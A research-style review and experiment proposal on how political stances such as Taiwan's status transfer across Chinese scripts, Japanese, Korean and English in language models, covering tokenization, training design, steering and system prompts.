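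Retrieved documents can change a model's answer about who owns a disputed territory. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) introduced a multilingual dataset of questions about such territories, and *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) tested how models answer them with and without documents. Several governments claim the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. GPT-4o named the PRC as the owner when asked in Chinese, in simplified or traditional characters, and Vietnam when asked in English, Malay, Tagalog or Vietnamese. When it was given English documents, its Chinese answers also changed to Vietnam, although most of the documents were neutral. Web search should therefore be off when testing what a model has learned.

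Vocabulary is harder to control for. Korean and Japanese both borrowed political words from Chinese, so a link based on borrowed words would affect both. That might explain why Kim and Kim's Korean and Japanese results were close to each other and far from the English ones, but the models' weaker command of both languages might also explain it. The shared vocabulary also varies by topic. For example, the Nanjing massacre is 南京大虐殺 in Japanese and 南京大屠杀 in Simplified Chinese, and the two names share only their first three characters. A test that averages over many topics could hide an effect that exists only where the names match.

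Finally, developers choose the languages in which they train models to answer political questions. China's rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, so companies have the strongest reason to control what their models say in Chinese. They may do little of this training in Japanese or Korean, which would keep pro-China answers rare in both. But if a company has included Japanese questions about Taiwan in its post-training, its model could give the PRC's position in Japanese without any transfer from Chinese.

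## An experiment that would separate script from language

Testing a finished model cannot settle how a stance reached its Japanese answers. A researcher can instead train a new stance into a model in Simplified Chinese only, then measure it in other scripts and languages. This section proposes such an experiment, and all the stance scores in its worked examples are invented.

In the nearest existing experiment, Weeber and colleagues trained a stance in English and measured it in five European languages. They leave other training languages and non-Western test languages to future work. Chinese and Japanese share borrowed words as well as characters. To isolate the effect of script, an experiment on these languages would also have to change the script of a sentence while keeping its words the same.

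### Training the stance

The experiment should use issues unrelated to China, such as university fees or road tolls. Japanese text is full of opinions about Taiwan, and some developers may have trained models to give fixed answers about it. They have little reason to do that for fees or tolls.

The researcher makes two versions of one model with Weeber and colleagues' training method, using statements in Simplified characters. One version learns to favour free university and the other to oppose it. As in Ko's index, a version's score is its probability of saying yes to a statement in favour, minus its probability of saying yes to a statement against. The effect of the training in any written form is then

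T = ½ (score of the version trained in favour − score of the version trained against).

If the two scores are +0.50 and −0.10, T is 0.30. Side effects that do not depend on the direction of the training, such as a general drift toward "yes", largely cancel out. The test statements should cover the same issues as the training statements but in new sentences, so that the model cannot just recall an answer.

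Chinese and Japanese both write "agree" as 同意, so a model trained to produce this token in Chinese might also produce it in Japanese. The result would look like transfer through the names and topics in the question. Numbered answers avoid this if "1" means yes in half of the questions and no in the other half.

Weeber and colleagues' method usually leaves the embeddings unchanged. Running the experiment once with the embeddings frozen and once with them trainable would show whether a script effect depends on training them. With frozen embeddings, the model's layers could still learn a response to a shared token.

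### One statement in eight written forms

The table shows how each test condition would write "University should be free", and what it changes.

| Written form | Example | What stays the same and what changes |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 大学应该免费 | Same language and script as the training |
| Traditional Chinese | 大學應該免費 | Same Chinese words, but four of the six characters change |
| Pinyin | Dàxué yīnggāi miǎnfèi | Same Chinese words, with no Han characters |
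| Ordinary Japanese | 大学は無料にすべきだ | New language, with some of the same characters |
| Japanese in kana | だいがくはむりょうにすべきだ | Same Japanese words, with no Han characters |
| Korean in Hangul | 대학은 무료여야 한다 | New language, with related words but no Han characters |
| Korean in mixed script | 大學은 無料여야 한다 | Same Korean words, with Han characters for the borrowed ones |
| English | University should be free | Same meaning, with neither the words nor the characters |

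The two most useful comparisons are within Japanese and within Korean, because only the writing changes while the words and grammar stay the same. Weeber and colleagues found that models answered translated statements somewhat differently from original ones, but this is not a problem in these comparisons because a Japanese sentence and its kana version come from the same translation.

Including Korean also helps address the objection that kana-only text looks strange. Adding Han characters makes a Japanese sentence more normal but a Korean sentence less normal, since modern Korean is written almost entirely in Hangul. If familiarity explained the results, adding the characters would increase transfer in Japanese and reduce it in Korean. If shared characters carry the stance, adding them should increase transfer in both.

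Korean mixed script uses the older character forms, so "university" is 大學, as in Traditional Chinese. If the model is trained on Simplified characters, the Korean test therefore needs words written with the same characters in both forms, such as 政府 (government) and 投票 (voting). Another solution is to repeat the training with the same text in Traditional characters.

The three views predict different patterns after training in Simplified Chinese. "Full" means about as much change as in Simplified Chinese, after allowing for how well the model reads each form.

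| Written form | Shared tokens carry stances | One stance for all languages | Script shows the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | Less where the characters differ | Full | Small |
| Pinyin | Small | Full | Unclear |
| Ordinary Japanese | Moderate | Full | Small |
| Japanese in kana | Small | Full | Small |
| Korean in Hangul | Small | Full | Small |
| Korean in mixed script | Moderate | Full | Small |
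| English | Small | Full | Small |

The last view makes no clear prediction for pinyin, because pinyin appears in textbooks and dictionaries from many places. It would be useful to add a Japanese headline with no kana as a condition. If the model uses script to work out the source, the headline should show more transfer than a full sentence, since nothing in it rules out a mainland writer.

Real models will probably show a mixture of these patterns, so the experiment has to estimate how much the script adds. Comparing ordinary Japanese with kana is not enough to do that.

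### Calculating the script contribution

Suppose that Chinese training moves a model's stance by 0.30 in ordinary Japanese and by 0.24 in Japanese written only in kana. The 0.06 difference could mean the shared characters carried some of the stance. It could also mean the model processes kana less well, which would weaken a stance learned in any language.

Training in English gives an estimate of the ordinary loss, since English shares no Han characters with Japanese. The script contribution is the loss after Chinese training minus the loss after English training:

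script contribution = (J_C − K_C) − (J_E − K_E),

where J is the effect T in ordinary Japanese, K is the effect in kana, and the subscripts C and E stand for Chinese and English training. Two invented cases show how it works.

| Invented case | J_C | K_C | J_E | K_E | Script contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no script effect | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | (0.30 − 0.24) − (0.28 − 0.23) = 0.01 |
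| Clear script effect | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.23 | (0.30 − 0.14) − (0.28 − 0.23) = 0.11 |

In both cases, Chinese training changes the model's answers in ordinary Japanese by 0.30, so a test without a kana condition could not distinguish them. In the case with almost no script effect, the stance evidently reached Japanese without needing the characters. In the other case, more than half of the change disappears when the characters are replaced with kana, compared with less than a fifth after English training.

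The calculation is valid only if the two kinds of training are equally strong. Suppose that writing in kana always reduces a shift in stance by a fifth, whichever language the training used. If Chinese training shifted the stance in ordinary Japanese by 0.60 and English training shifted it by 0.30, the reductions would be 0.12 and 0.06. The formula would then give a script contribution of 0.06 where none exists.

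The best remedy is to adjust the amount of training until training in Chinese and training in English shift the model's stances in ordinary Japanese by about the same amount, as in the two invented cases. Matching the shifts in Chinese and English would not be enough, because Chinese might transfer to Japanese better than English does for reasons other than script.

Researchers should also report each loss as a share of the effect in ordinary Japanese. Gaber and colleagues use a ratio for a similar reason when they measure how facts transfer between languages. If a model learns everything better, both the numerator and the denominator rise, so its transfer score does not increase.

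English may be a poor comparison because Weeber and colleagues suggest that it acts as a model's "first language", so an English stance might reach unusual forms of Japanese more easily than a stance from any other language. Repeating the control with Korean training in Hangul would check this. Korean in Hangul shares no characters with Japanese, but it has much of the same borrowed vocabulary.

### Problems with kana

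Subtracting the English result removes the usual drop in comprehension caused by kana only if the model can read kana reasonably well. If it can barely read kana, K_C and K_E will both be close to zero, and the formula will mostly compare the effects in ordinary Japanese.

Models have trouble connecting characters with their sounds. *EXECUTE* (2025), a test of how models handle parts of words, tested whether models could turn kanji into hiragana and found only partial understanding. In *YOMI-Bench* (2026), a test of kanji readings, some Japanese models gave correct readings but did badly at choosing rhyming words, even when the words were in hiragana. Evidently, a model that can give a word's reading cannot always use it in other tasks.

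Ability also differs greatly between models. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Grapheme-to-Phoneme Conversion*, Koriyama (2026) had more than 30 models give the kana readings of 3,000 Japanese sentences. With the better of two methods, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an error rate of 0.52%, while the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 had a rate of 43%. A small model could therefore be a bad choice for this experiment, even though it takes less compute to train.

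A simple check before any political training is to ask factual questions in ordinary Japanese and in kana, and use only models that answer both about equally well. A script control passed a similar check in *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve, 2025), which trained small programs to recognise the topic of a sentence in up to 194 languages. Converting all the text to Latin letters left average accuracy within a language at 66.7%, while accuracy across languages rose from 20.1% to 22.5%. Because the conversion had not made the task harder in general, the change across languages was easier to interpret.

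Kana may not pass as easily, but some of the difficulty is avoidable. Spaces between words help, as they do in Japanese books for small children. The test should also leave out words that become ambiguous without kanji, such as こうえん, which can mean a park (公園), a lecture (講演) or sponsorship (後援).

Converting text to kana introduces errors. Koriyama gives the example of 米原発, which means "American nuclear power plant" when read as *bei-genpatsu* and "departing from Maibara" when read as *maibara-hatsu*. The best conventional program got 1.03% of kana wrong, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6. "University should be free" has 14 kana, so 460 statements of that length would contain about 33 errors if converted by Claude and 66 if converted by the conventional program. A Japanese speaker could correct them in a day or two.

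The researcher should also check what kind of kana the program produces. Koriyama's method is for speech software and spells words as they sound, so 今日は ("today", as the topic of a sentence) becomes キョーワ. The ordinary kana spelling, きょうは, will be far more common in a model's training data.

Some leftover errors would do little harm. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) tested eleven models on Japanese exam questions with added typing mistakes. Replacing a word with another of the same sound, such as 参加 (participation) with 酸化 (oxidation), had little effect, while mistyped letters that produced nonsense lowered accuracy consistently. But the study changed only about a tenth of the eligible words or characters in each question and did not test text entirely in kana.

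A harder problem is that removing the characters from the page may not remove them from the model's processing. *日本語 LLMは内部でどの表記を経由するか* ("Which script do Japanese language models pass through internally?"), by 石田, 辻村 and colleagues, used the logit lens, which estimates at each layer what token the model would write if it stopped there. When a model trained mainly on Japanese was about to write a word in hiragana, its middle layers often favoured the kanji form. It scored 0.405 on the paper's measure of this tendency, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for models based mainly on English and for models adapted to Japanese later.

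The finding concerns writing kana, but something similar could happen when a model reads it. If the model converts だいがく to 大学 internally, a stance tied to the characters could survive in the kana condition. The experiment would then underestimate the script's contribution, most of all in Japanese-centred models. An estimate near zero would be more convincing from a model without this tendency.

### A test inside ordinary Japanese

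The two reforms changed the characters differently, so an experiment can test the effect of script without using kana. Some Japanese words match only the Simplified spelling, including 大学 (university), 学校 (school) and 医学 (medicine). Others match only the Traditional spelling, including 農業 (farming), 環境 (environment) and 動物 (animals).

The researcher would train one pair of models in Simplified characters and another on exactly the same text in Traditional characters, then test both in ordinary Japanese. If shared tokens matter, Simplified training should have more effect on statements about universities and schools, and Traditional training more effect on statements about farming and animals. The calculation is again a difference of differences:

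spelling effect = (A_S − B_S) − (A_T − B_T),

where A is the average effect for words that match Simplified, B is the average for words that match Traditional, and the subscripts give the script of the training. In an invented case, Simplified training produces effects of 0.32 and 0.26, and Traditional training produces 0.27 and 0.29. The spelling effect is (0.32 − 0.26) − (0.27 − 0.29) = 0.08.

If opinions on schools are easier to change than opinions on farming, they will be easier to change after both kinds of training, and the difference will cancel out. Both other views predict a spelling effect of zero, because a model with a single stance would respond the same way regardless of spelling, and a model that uses script to identify the source would identify every test sentence as Japanese.

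Japan's old character forms allow an even closer comparison. Before the postwar reform, Japanese also wrote "university" as 大學. Changing 大学は無料にすべきだ to 大學は無料にすべきだ keeps the sentence Japanese and readable, but its word for "university" now matches Traditional Chinese instead of Simplified. The old spelling looks dated, but this is true whichever script the model was trained on, so it should not by itself explain a difference between the two kinds of training.

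The test depends on tokens, so the researcher has to check how the model's tokenizer divides each sentence. Sentences with a longer token such as 大学は are useful controls, because the characters match the Chinese but the tokens do not.

*Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) uses a similar design, examining Dutch and English words with the same written form while varying how much vocabulary the languages share. It cites earlier evidence that the advantage of related words depends on how much of each language a model is trained on and in what order. A finished model's training history could affect the results here in the same way, and only controlling the pretraining would fully solve this problem.

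### Twin models with separate tokens

The strongest test would be to pretrain two models on the same Chinese, Japanese, Korean and English text, in the same order. One model would use an ordinary shared vocabulary. The other would give every token in Japanese text a separate ID, so 大学 would have one embedding in Chinese text and another in Japanese text.

Both models should split the text into tokens at the same places. Limisiewicz and colleagues separated languages by building a new tokenizer for each language, which also changed the length of the tokens. Their Chinese tokens averaged 1.56 characters, compared with 2.03 for ordinary byte-pair encoding. Renumbering the tokens after splitting the text, as *False Friends Are Not Foes* does, avoids this change in length.

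The researcher could add the stance during pretraining by including Chinese articles that argue for or against made-up proposals, such as an annual tax on unused bicycles. Because the proposals are made up, the researcher would know exactly how many articles in each language discuss them, as Gaber and colleagues did for their invented facts. Small models often cannot answer questions reliably, but the researcher can compare the probabilities they give to an approving and a disapproving sentence in Japanese.

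If shared tokens carry stances, the ordinary model should transfer them to Japanese clearly more than its twin does. Transfer to Korean and English should be about the same in both models, since the tokens for those languages have not changed. If the model instead learns one stance for all languages without shared tokens, both models should transfer it equally well to Japanese too.

But separate numbers stop Japanese and Chinese from sharing embeddings and also let the model identify a text as Japanese from the first token. A drop in transfer could therefore mean that the model had become better at telling the sources apart. Putting a language label at the start of every document for both models would reduce this difference between them.

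A third model could separate the two explanations more fully. Gaber and colleagues gave rewritten Arabic words their own tokens but shared 99% of each embedding's values with the matching English word. The remaining 1% was enough to mark the language, and the transfer score was 10.5%, not far below the 12.6% with fully shared tokens. If a third model built this way carried a stance into Japanese nearly as well as the ordinary model, the loss in the separated twin would have to come from the lack of sharing.

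Sharing only some tokens between Chinese and Japanese would show how much overlap is needed for stances to carry over. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* included a condition with only 1,000 shared tokens. A Chinese-Japanese version could share either the most common words or only the words in the test. All of these experiments would take much more compute than training an existing model further. The models in *False Friends Are Not Foes* had only 85 million parameters apart from their embeddings, and it is uncertain whether models that small can produce a consistent stance across different wordings.

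### Agreement bias and unstable answers

These comparisons mean little if the answers do not reflect a stance. Ko's pilot study shows how easily an answer can be mistaken for one. Ko put 15 questions, once each, to several models, including a version of NVIDIA's Bolt that somebody had edited to refuse less. In Traditional characters, the edited model answered yes when asked whether Taiwan is part of the PRC, while the original answered no, which made it look as if the edit had uncovered a hidden stance.

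The full study did not support this. The probability of yes had risen only from 0.42 to 0.60, and it stayed below 0.10 with two other wordings of the question. The edited model had become more likely to answer yes to statements on both sides. A similar edit to Qwen did change its stance. In Traditional characters, its average probability of yes fell from 0.59 to 0.33 for statements on the PRC's side and rose slightly for statements on the other side.

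Paired statements can distinguish these cases, but both should be phrased without negation. "University should be free" is better paired with "Students should pay for university" than with "University should not be free". Ko warns that a model asked whether a negated statement is true may ignore the negation and respond to the claim inside it.

Political answers also change with the wording. Weeber and colleagues tested for this with an earlier framework by Ceron and colleagues. A stance had to be consistent across 30 sampled answers and survive paraphrases, a new question template and a change in the order of the options. It also had to reverse when the statement was negated or replaced by its opposite. Only six of their 15 models passed at least half the tests. Some passes are due to luck, since a model that answers at random will give the same answer in both orders half the time.

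The proposed experiment should run these checks in all eight written forms before training. If a model's answers are stable in ordinary Japanese but not in kana, its kana score will be close to zero for reasons unrelated to script. The experiment should also repeat the checks after training, because training may make the model answer Japanese questions in Chinese.

Weeber and colleagues sampled 30 answers to every question, which takes a lot of compute. If a model's probabilities can be read directly, one pass per question is enough. Ko compared the two methods on 396 prompts, with 20 sampled answers for each, and found that the two estimates always fell on the same side of 0.5 and differed by 0.06 on average.

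Even a stable choice between yes and no may not match what a model writes freely, as Röttger and colleagues found in work Ko cites. A smaller set of open questions would therefore be a useful check. Another model could rate the answers on a scale from entirely positive to entirely negative, as Weeber and colleagues did with short opinion pieces. The rater should be given all the Japanese answers in ordinary spelling so that the script cannot influence its rating. The experiment should also record which script the tested model writes in, because when Ko asked open questions in Traditional characters, the unedited Qwen wrote 42 of its 81 answers in Simplified ones.

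### How many statements and training runs

Ko's results give a rough idea of how many pairs of statements the experiment needs. With 16 pairs, the estimate of Bolt's script gap had a margin of about 0.19 on either side. That margin would be too wide to be useful here, because a script contribution estimated at 0.11 could easily be zero.

The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. To reduce it to 0.05 at the same spread, the experiment needs

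n = 16 × (0.19 / 0.05)² ≈ 231,

or roughly 230 pairs. In the invented case with a clear script effect, the interval would then run from 0.06 to 0.16. In the other case, it would run from −0.04 to 0.06, which rules out a large effect but not a small one. A true contribution of 0.05 would be statistically significant only about half of the time, while one of 0.07 would be significant about 80% of the time.

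The estimate depends heavily on the model. Qwen's answers to the same 16 pairs gave a margin of only 0.08, and at that spread about 40 pairs would be enough. But measuring the script contribution could take more pairs than measuring Ko's script gap, because it compares four effects rather than two scores for each pair. If their errors were independent and of similar size, the number of pairs would double to about 460. Using the same statements in every condition should keep the number below that, because a badly worded statement affects all the scores.

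The statements also need to cover many issues, because ten statements about university fees partly measure the same thing. If results within an issue correlate at 0.1, using ten statements per issue requires 1.9 times as many pairs for the same margin.

With 230 pairs, three wordings of each question and eight written forms, every trained model has to answer 11,040 prompts, which takes a modest amount of computing for a model of ordinary size. Training will probably take more, because each model needs to be trained several times. Two runs on the same data can end with somewhat different stances. Ko's intervals cover only the variation between statements, and adding more statements does not reduce the variation between runs. Five runs for each direction in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English would require 30 trained models, and the margin should then include differences between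 runs as well as between statements.

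## Design choices that could limit or amplify the effect

A developer can change how a model processes Chinese and Japanese text, what text it learns from, and how it answers once trained. Researchers have tested how many of these choices affect accuracy or speed, but very few have been tested for their effect on political stances, so most predictions rest on the three views. If a model learns one stance for all languages, changes to characters and tokens should matter little, and only changes to the data or later training should change its answers. The other two views predict larger effects, sometimes in opposite directions.

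### Separate tokens for Chinese and Japanese

A tokenizer can give 台湾 different IDs in Chinese and Japanese text, so that mainland text no longer changes the embedding the model uses for Japanese. If shared tokens carry stances, separate IDs should greatly reduce transfer. If the model uses script to identify the source, separate IDs should help mainly with headlines that contain no kana, because the ID would now indicate the language. The script gap should stay the same on all three views, because the change does not affect how the model processes the two Chinese scripts.

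The extra memory is modest. The new vocabulary has

|V_C| + |V_J| − |O|

tokens, where V_C and V_J are the tokens that occur in Chinese and Japanese and O is the set the developer still allows them to share. Separating 10,000 tokens in a model the size of the smaller LLM-jp-4 would add about 41 million input values, or 0.5% of the total.

The loss of useful transfer is a bigger problem. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, removing all shared tokens cut accuracy on the sentence-pair task, which the models had learned in English, from 74.6% to 42.7% in Spanish and from 69.4% to 35.0% in German. A Japanese model built this way might avoid mainland stances but also miss much of what it could learn from Chinese text. The method also scales badly. Limisiewicz and colleagues did not try it with 20 languages because their vocabulary of 120,000 tokens would have left only 6,000 for each.

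A developer could give only a few political words, such as 台湾 and 中国, separate tokens in Chinese and Japanese, but the evidence on partial separation is mixed. In the English-to-English condition of *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, a model with 1,000 shared tokens at first did no better than one with none, but late in training it caught up with a model that shared all its tokens. The words that Chinese and Japanese still share might similarly reconnect the two languages. However, Gaber and colleagues found that sharing only some tokens did little to carry facts between English and Arabic.

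The tokenizer also has to identify the language before it can choose a token. If a user types only 台湾独立, which could be Chinese or Japanese, the tokenizer could choose the wrong one.

### Labels for language and source

Developers can also put a label in front of each training document. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) does this with web addresses, then drops them at the end of training so that the model also works without them. The method made pretraining up to 33% faster with almost no extra computation, and adding a suitable address to a prompt could make the output less harmful.

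Labels should matter most if the model uses script to infer where a text comes from. If a label gives the source, the model should rely less on the characters, so the label "Taiwan" might produce a Taiwanese answer to a question in Simplified characters. The label "Chinese" covers both Simplified and Traditional text, so it would leave the gap between answers in the two scripts in place. If shared tokens carry stances, labels should reduce transfer less, because Chinese and Japanese text would still train the same embedding for 台湾.

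Users do not label their questions by region, so the company running the model would have to choose the labels. Simplified characters are also standard in Singapore, so labelling every Simplified question "mainland China" would give Singaporeans Beijing's view.

Training with labels can also make a model worse at reading unlabeled text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained on artificial languages with labels were worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt. The same problem could arise with a headline without kana, which is also a short prompt.

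*MAPLE* (2026) has the most suitable design for testing stances. It trained 33 models from scratch on news articles, with or without the source address, country and continent, and otherwise kept the data, architecture and tokenizer the same. It studied questions whose answers depend on place. Repeating the comparison with articles from Beijing, Taipei and Tokyo, and testing the models on political statements, would show whether these labels keep the stances from each place separate.

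### One form for all Chinese text

A developer can convert all Chinese text to Simplified or to Traditional characters before training, and do the same with users' questions. The two versions of a statement then become identical, so the script gap disappears whichever explanation of it is right. This still leaves the problem of which stance the model will express.

Suppose again that mainland writers affirm that Taiwan is part of the PRC with probability 0.95 and Taiwanese writers with probability 0.05. About 66% of the documents that mention Taiwan in Ko's web sample are in Simplified characters. A model that copies its sources but cannot tell them apart would affirm the claim with probability

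0.66 × 0.95 + 0.34 × 0.05 ≈ 0.64.

When the model could tell the scripts apart, its probability of answering "yes" was 0.91 in Simplified and 0.07 in Traditional. Merging the scripts closes this gap, but a user in Taipei then gets "yes" instead of "no". With the proportions of the whole sample, 85% Simplified and 15% Traditional, the probability of "yes" would be about 0.82. The model would still recognize some sources by their regional vocabulary, so the real shift might be smaller.

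The terms in Ko's documents show the same imbalance. In Traditional documents about Taiwan, terms that treat the ROC as a state are about three times as common as PRC terms. But in the merged collection, about 10.9% of documents would have a PRC term and 6.8% an ROC term. To make the two equally common, a developer would have to count each Traditional document about Taiwan 2.6 times. This would balance the vocabulary, which is only a rough guide to opinion.

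Converting all Chinese text to one form also changes which Japanese words match it. If the text is all Simplified, the Japanese words 台湾 (Taiwan) and 中国 (China) match both Taiwanese and mainland writing, while 統一 (unification) and 憲法 (constitution) match neither. If it is all Traditional, 台湾 and 中国 match neither, while 統一 and 憲法 match both. So if shared tokens carry stances, converting to Traditional would protect the Japanese word for Taiwan from stances in Chinese text but expose the Japanese word for unification to those in mainland writing.

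Converting text between Simplified and Traditional characters barely changes its length, but it loses some distinctions between characters and leaves the content unchanged. Academia Sinica's chatbot gave mainland China's answers in Traditional characters after this kind of conversion. A developer who wants the model to write both scripts could instead convert each document to one of the two at random. The script would then no longer identify the source, but the larger body of mainland text would still have the most influence.

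### Romanization, characters and bytes

Romanization also removes the script gap, because 台湾 and 台灣 both become *Táiwān*. It would separate most Chinese political words from their Japanese counterparts (*Zhōngguó* and *Chūgoku*, *zhèngfǔ* and *seifu*), so if shared tokens carry stances, there should be less transfer. The name of Taiwan is an exception, because its Chinese, Japanese and English spellings are identical without tone marks.

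Romanization reduced accuracy in earlier experiments, and it also makes it hard to turn an answer back into characters. Zheng and Zhou collected 1,000 pairs of words that sound the same apart from tone, and 229 of the pairs were spelled identically even with tone marks. Their pinyin text also took about 10% more tokens than the original, though a tokenizer built from whole syllables made it about 2% shorter.

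Adding romanized text alongside the characters could amplify transfer. *CORI* (2024) did this for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese, and trained the model to represent the two spellings more similarly. Performance across the languages improved. Political associations might also transfer more easily, including to Korean, which shares sounds with Chinese but few written characters.

Splitting text into single characters or bytes increases overlap further, because the characters that Chinese and Japanese names share are no longer merged into longer tokens. This should increase transfer if shared tokens carry stances, but should have little effect if the model uses script to identify a text's source, because kana still mark text as Japanese.

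The drawback of smaller tokens is that each text needs more of them. Limisiewicz and colleagues' BPE tokenizer fitted an average of 2.03 Chinese characters into each token, so using single characters would roughly double the number of tokens, and using bytes, at three per character, would multiply it by about six. Much of the extra overlap between bytes would also be meaningless, like the two bytes that 灣 ("bay") shares with 火 ("fire").

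Overlap between parts of characters is more meaningful. *Chinese-Japanese Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Using Sub-character Level Information* (2019) split characters into components and strokes, and got better translations than with whole characters. For example, 湾 and 灣 share the "water" component, and 国 and 國 share the outer box. Such shared parts could link all three written standards even where the reforms gave them different forms of a character.

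### Adding Japanese to an existing model

The Swallow project added 11,176 Japanese tokens to Llama 2, which had needed three tokens, one per byte, for 猫 ("cat"). According to *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation*, this reduced the number of tokens in Japanese text by 56.2% and made generating it up to 78% more efficient. Most of the model's abilities were similar to those of a version trained the same way without the new tokens, but its summaries were 5–15% worse.

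The tokenizer uses the new tokens for Chinese as well as Japanese, so if 台湾 becomes a single token, it will also appear in Chinese questions. Swallow's further training was 90% Japanese and 10% English, so Japanese writing would shape the token's later associations. If shared tokens carry stances, the model's Chinese answers about Taiwan might shift toward Japanese views. A model with a large Chinese vocabulary, such as Qwen, probably already has a token for 台湾, and adding others would not replace it.

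The additional pretraining probably matters more than the tokens added to the vocabulary. Swallow was trained on about 100 billion more tokens, which raised its average Japanese scores by about 7 points and lowered its average English scores by 2 to 5. If a model has one stance for all languages, training on a large amount of Japanese text should change its answers in Chinese too. If the model instead uses script as a cue to where a text comes from, the training should mainly change its Japanese answers and leave the script gap unchanged.

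The results for Japanese models built on Qwen fit the second prediction slightly better, because some kept mainland restrictions when Ito and Takaguchi questioned them in Chinese. But nobody measured those models in Japanese, and their developers had also trained them in other ways.

When developers train a model further on new text, they often mix in some of the original training text so that the model doesn't forget what it knew. Swallow's training included English for this reason. A company that did the same with Chinese text for a Qwen-based model would probably preserve the model's Chinese stances as well as its ability to use Chinese.

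### More Traditional Chinese text

Ko thinks more text from Taiwan is the most likely lasting remedy. Taiwan's Artificial Intelligence Basic Act, in force since January 2026, directs the government to make more data available for AI and to ensure that the data reflects the country's cultural diversity.

Training on more Traditional Chinese text could widen the gap between scripts. If the model uses script to infer where a text comes from, the new text would teach it more about what Taiwanese writers say and nothing new about Simplified text. For example, if Bolt's score in Traditional characters rose from +0.58 to +0.80 while its Simplified score stayed at +0.05, the gap would grow from 0.53 to 0.75. If the model has one stance across scripts and languages, both scores should rise, and its Japanese answers should shift in the same direction. If shared tokens carry stances, the Japanese words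 統一 and 憲法 should pick up Taiwanese associations, but 台湾, which is written 台灣 in Traditional Chinese, should not.

The only comparison of this kind concerns vocabulary. Lyu and colleagues tested 11 models, including two built for Traditional Chinese, on regional names for everyday things. Breeze, one of those two, was the only model about equally accurate in both scripts. The other, Taiwan-LLM, was also pretrained mainly on Traditional Chinese but did better in Simplified. The amount of Traditional text is evidently not enough by itself to make a model equally accurate in both scripts, perhaps because some of that text contains mainland words.

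### Training for the same answer in both scripts

Consistency training would target the gap directly. The developer shows the model the same statement in both scripts and penalises any difference between the answers, for example with

loss = L + λ(p_T − p_S)²,

where L is the ordinary training loss, p_T and p_S are the probabilities of "yes" in Traditional and Simplified characters, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For Bolt's answers to "Taiwan is part of the PRC", the squared difference is (0.06 − 0.91)², or about 0.72.

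The penalty falls to zero whether both probabilities become 0.06 or both become 0.91, so consistency training does not determine which answer is right. If the developer does not choose a target, the model will settle on whichever answer is harder to change. Choosing a target is a political decision made openly, which may be better than ending up with a stance that nobody chose.

Ko describes this kind of training as a more principled but more expensive remedy and has not tried it. *Efficient Training of Robust Traditional Chinese LLaMA-1B on a Single Consumer GPU* (2025) uses similar tools, including DPO, to stop a small model from mixing Simplified Chinese, Japanese or English into Traditional Chinese answers. This makes the script of the answers consistent but does not do the same for their political stances.

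It is uncertain how training in Chinese would affect answers in Japanese. Weeber and colleagues' uniform shifts across five languages suggest that a new answer in Chinese could spread to Japanese, as expected if the model has one stance across languages. If the model uses script to identify where a text comes from, it might learn only that answers in the two Chinese scripts should agree. The training examples should also leave out regional vocabulary, so that users in Taipei and Beijing still get different words for "pineapple".

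### Steering and system prompts

Ko tested two ways to change a finished model. The first was activation steering, on the version of Bolt edited to refuse less. Ko recorded the model's internal values for statements about Taiwan in both scripts and calculated the average difference, a. To remove whatever merely reflects the script, Ko did the same for statements about other countries, which gave c, and subtracted the part of a that points in the same direction:

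v = a − (a·c / ‖c‖²) c.

Adding v to the model's internal values should have made Simplified questions look more like Traditional ones. On eight pairs Ko had not used to calculate v, the Simplified score started at +0.35 and the gap at 0.39. At every strength that left the model working, the score changed by at most 0.03 and the gap by at most 0.02. At a hundred times the basic strength, the model also failed on the control statements.

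The failure is informative because v reliably distinguished the two scripts in the new statements. A pattern can indicate which script a model is reading without causing its answer. But Ko tried this on only one model, and writing the change permanently into the model's weights might work better.

A direction calculated from pro-ROC and pro-PRC answers had slightly more effect. It raised scores on eight new pairs by 0.04 to 0.06 but narrowed the gap only from 0.14 to 0.13. Reversing the direction lowered scores by 0.07 to 0.11, so the method can push a model toward either side.

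Ko's other remedy was a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's question. Four sentences in Traditional Chinese cut the edited Qwen's script gap from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its scores to between +0.93 and +0.97. But the prompt supplied the answers by stating that the Republic of China (Taiwan) is a sovereign state outside the PRC's jurisdiction and instructing the model not to present Beijing's claims as fact. Ko expects that a prompt asserting the opposite would work too.

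The model's score on the Tiananmen statements rose from +0.42 to +0.86 in Simplified characters even though the prompt did not mention 1989, so this change goes beyond following instructions. The prompt also described the user as living in Taiwan, and the model may have answered as a Taiwanese source would. A prompt that gave only the user's location would test this. Ko did not test the prompt in Japanese, and it works only where a company includes it.

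### Testing in every script

Developers cannot correct a difference between languages or scripts that they have not measured. In its bias statement for Bolt, quoted by Ko, NVIDIA describes its tests as "constrained to English-language inputs" and does not promise equal behaviour across languages. Bolt scored +0.57 in English and +0.58 in Traditional Chinese, so testing in either alone would have missed its score of +0.05 in Simplified Chinese.

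Keyword filters can miss political material if they don't cover variant forms of the same characters. A pattern that contains only 台灣, the traditional Chinese form of "Taiwan", will not match 台湾, the form used in simplified Chinese and Japanese. NVIDIA used keywords and text patterns to remove nationalist material from AI-generated training data, but does not specify in its documentation whether these cover Chinese.

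Testing more scripts would take few extra prompts. Ko's 22 pairs, in three wordings and three written forms, come to 396 prompts, and adding ordinary Japanese and Korean would bring the total to 660. Ko also recommends varying the name of the state, publishing the reference answers and reporting opinions separately from facts. For a model that people will use in Japan, the test should include short headlines without kana, which give the model the least evidence of the language.

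The table separates effects that researchers have measured on political stances from those that only follow from one or more of the three views.

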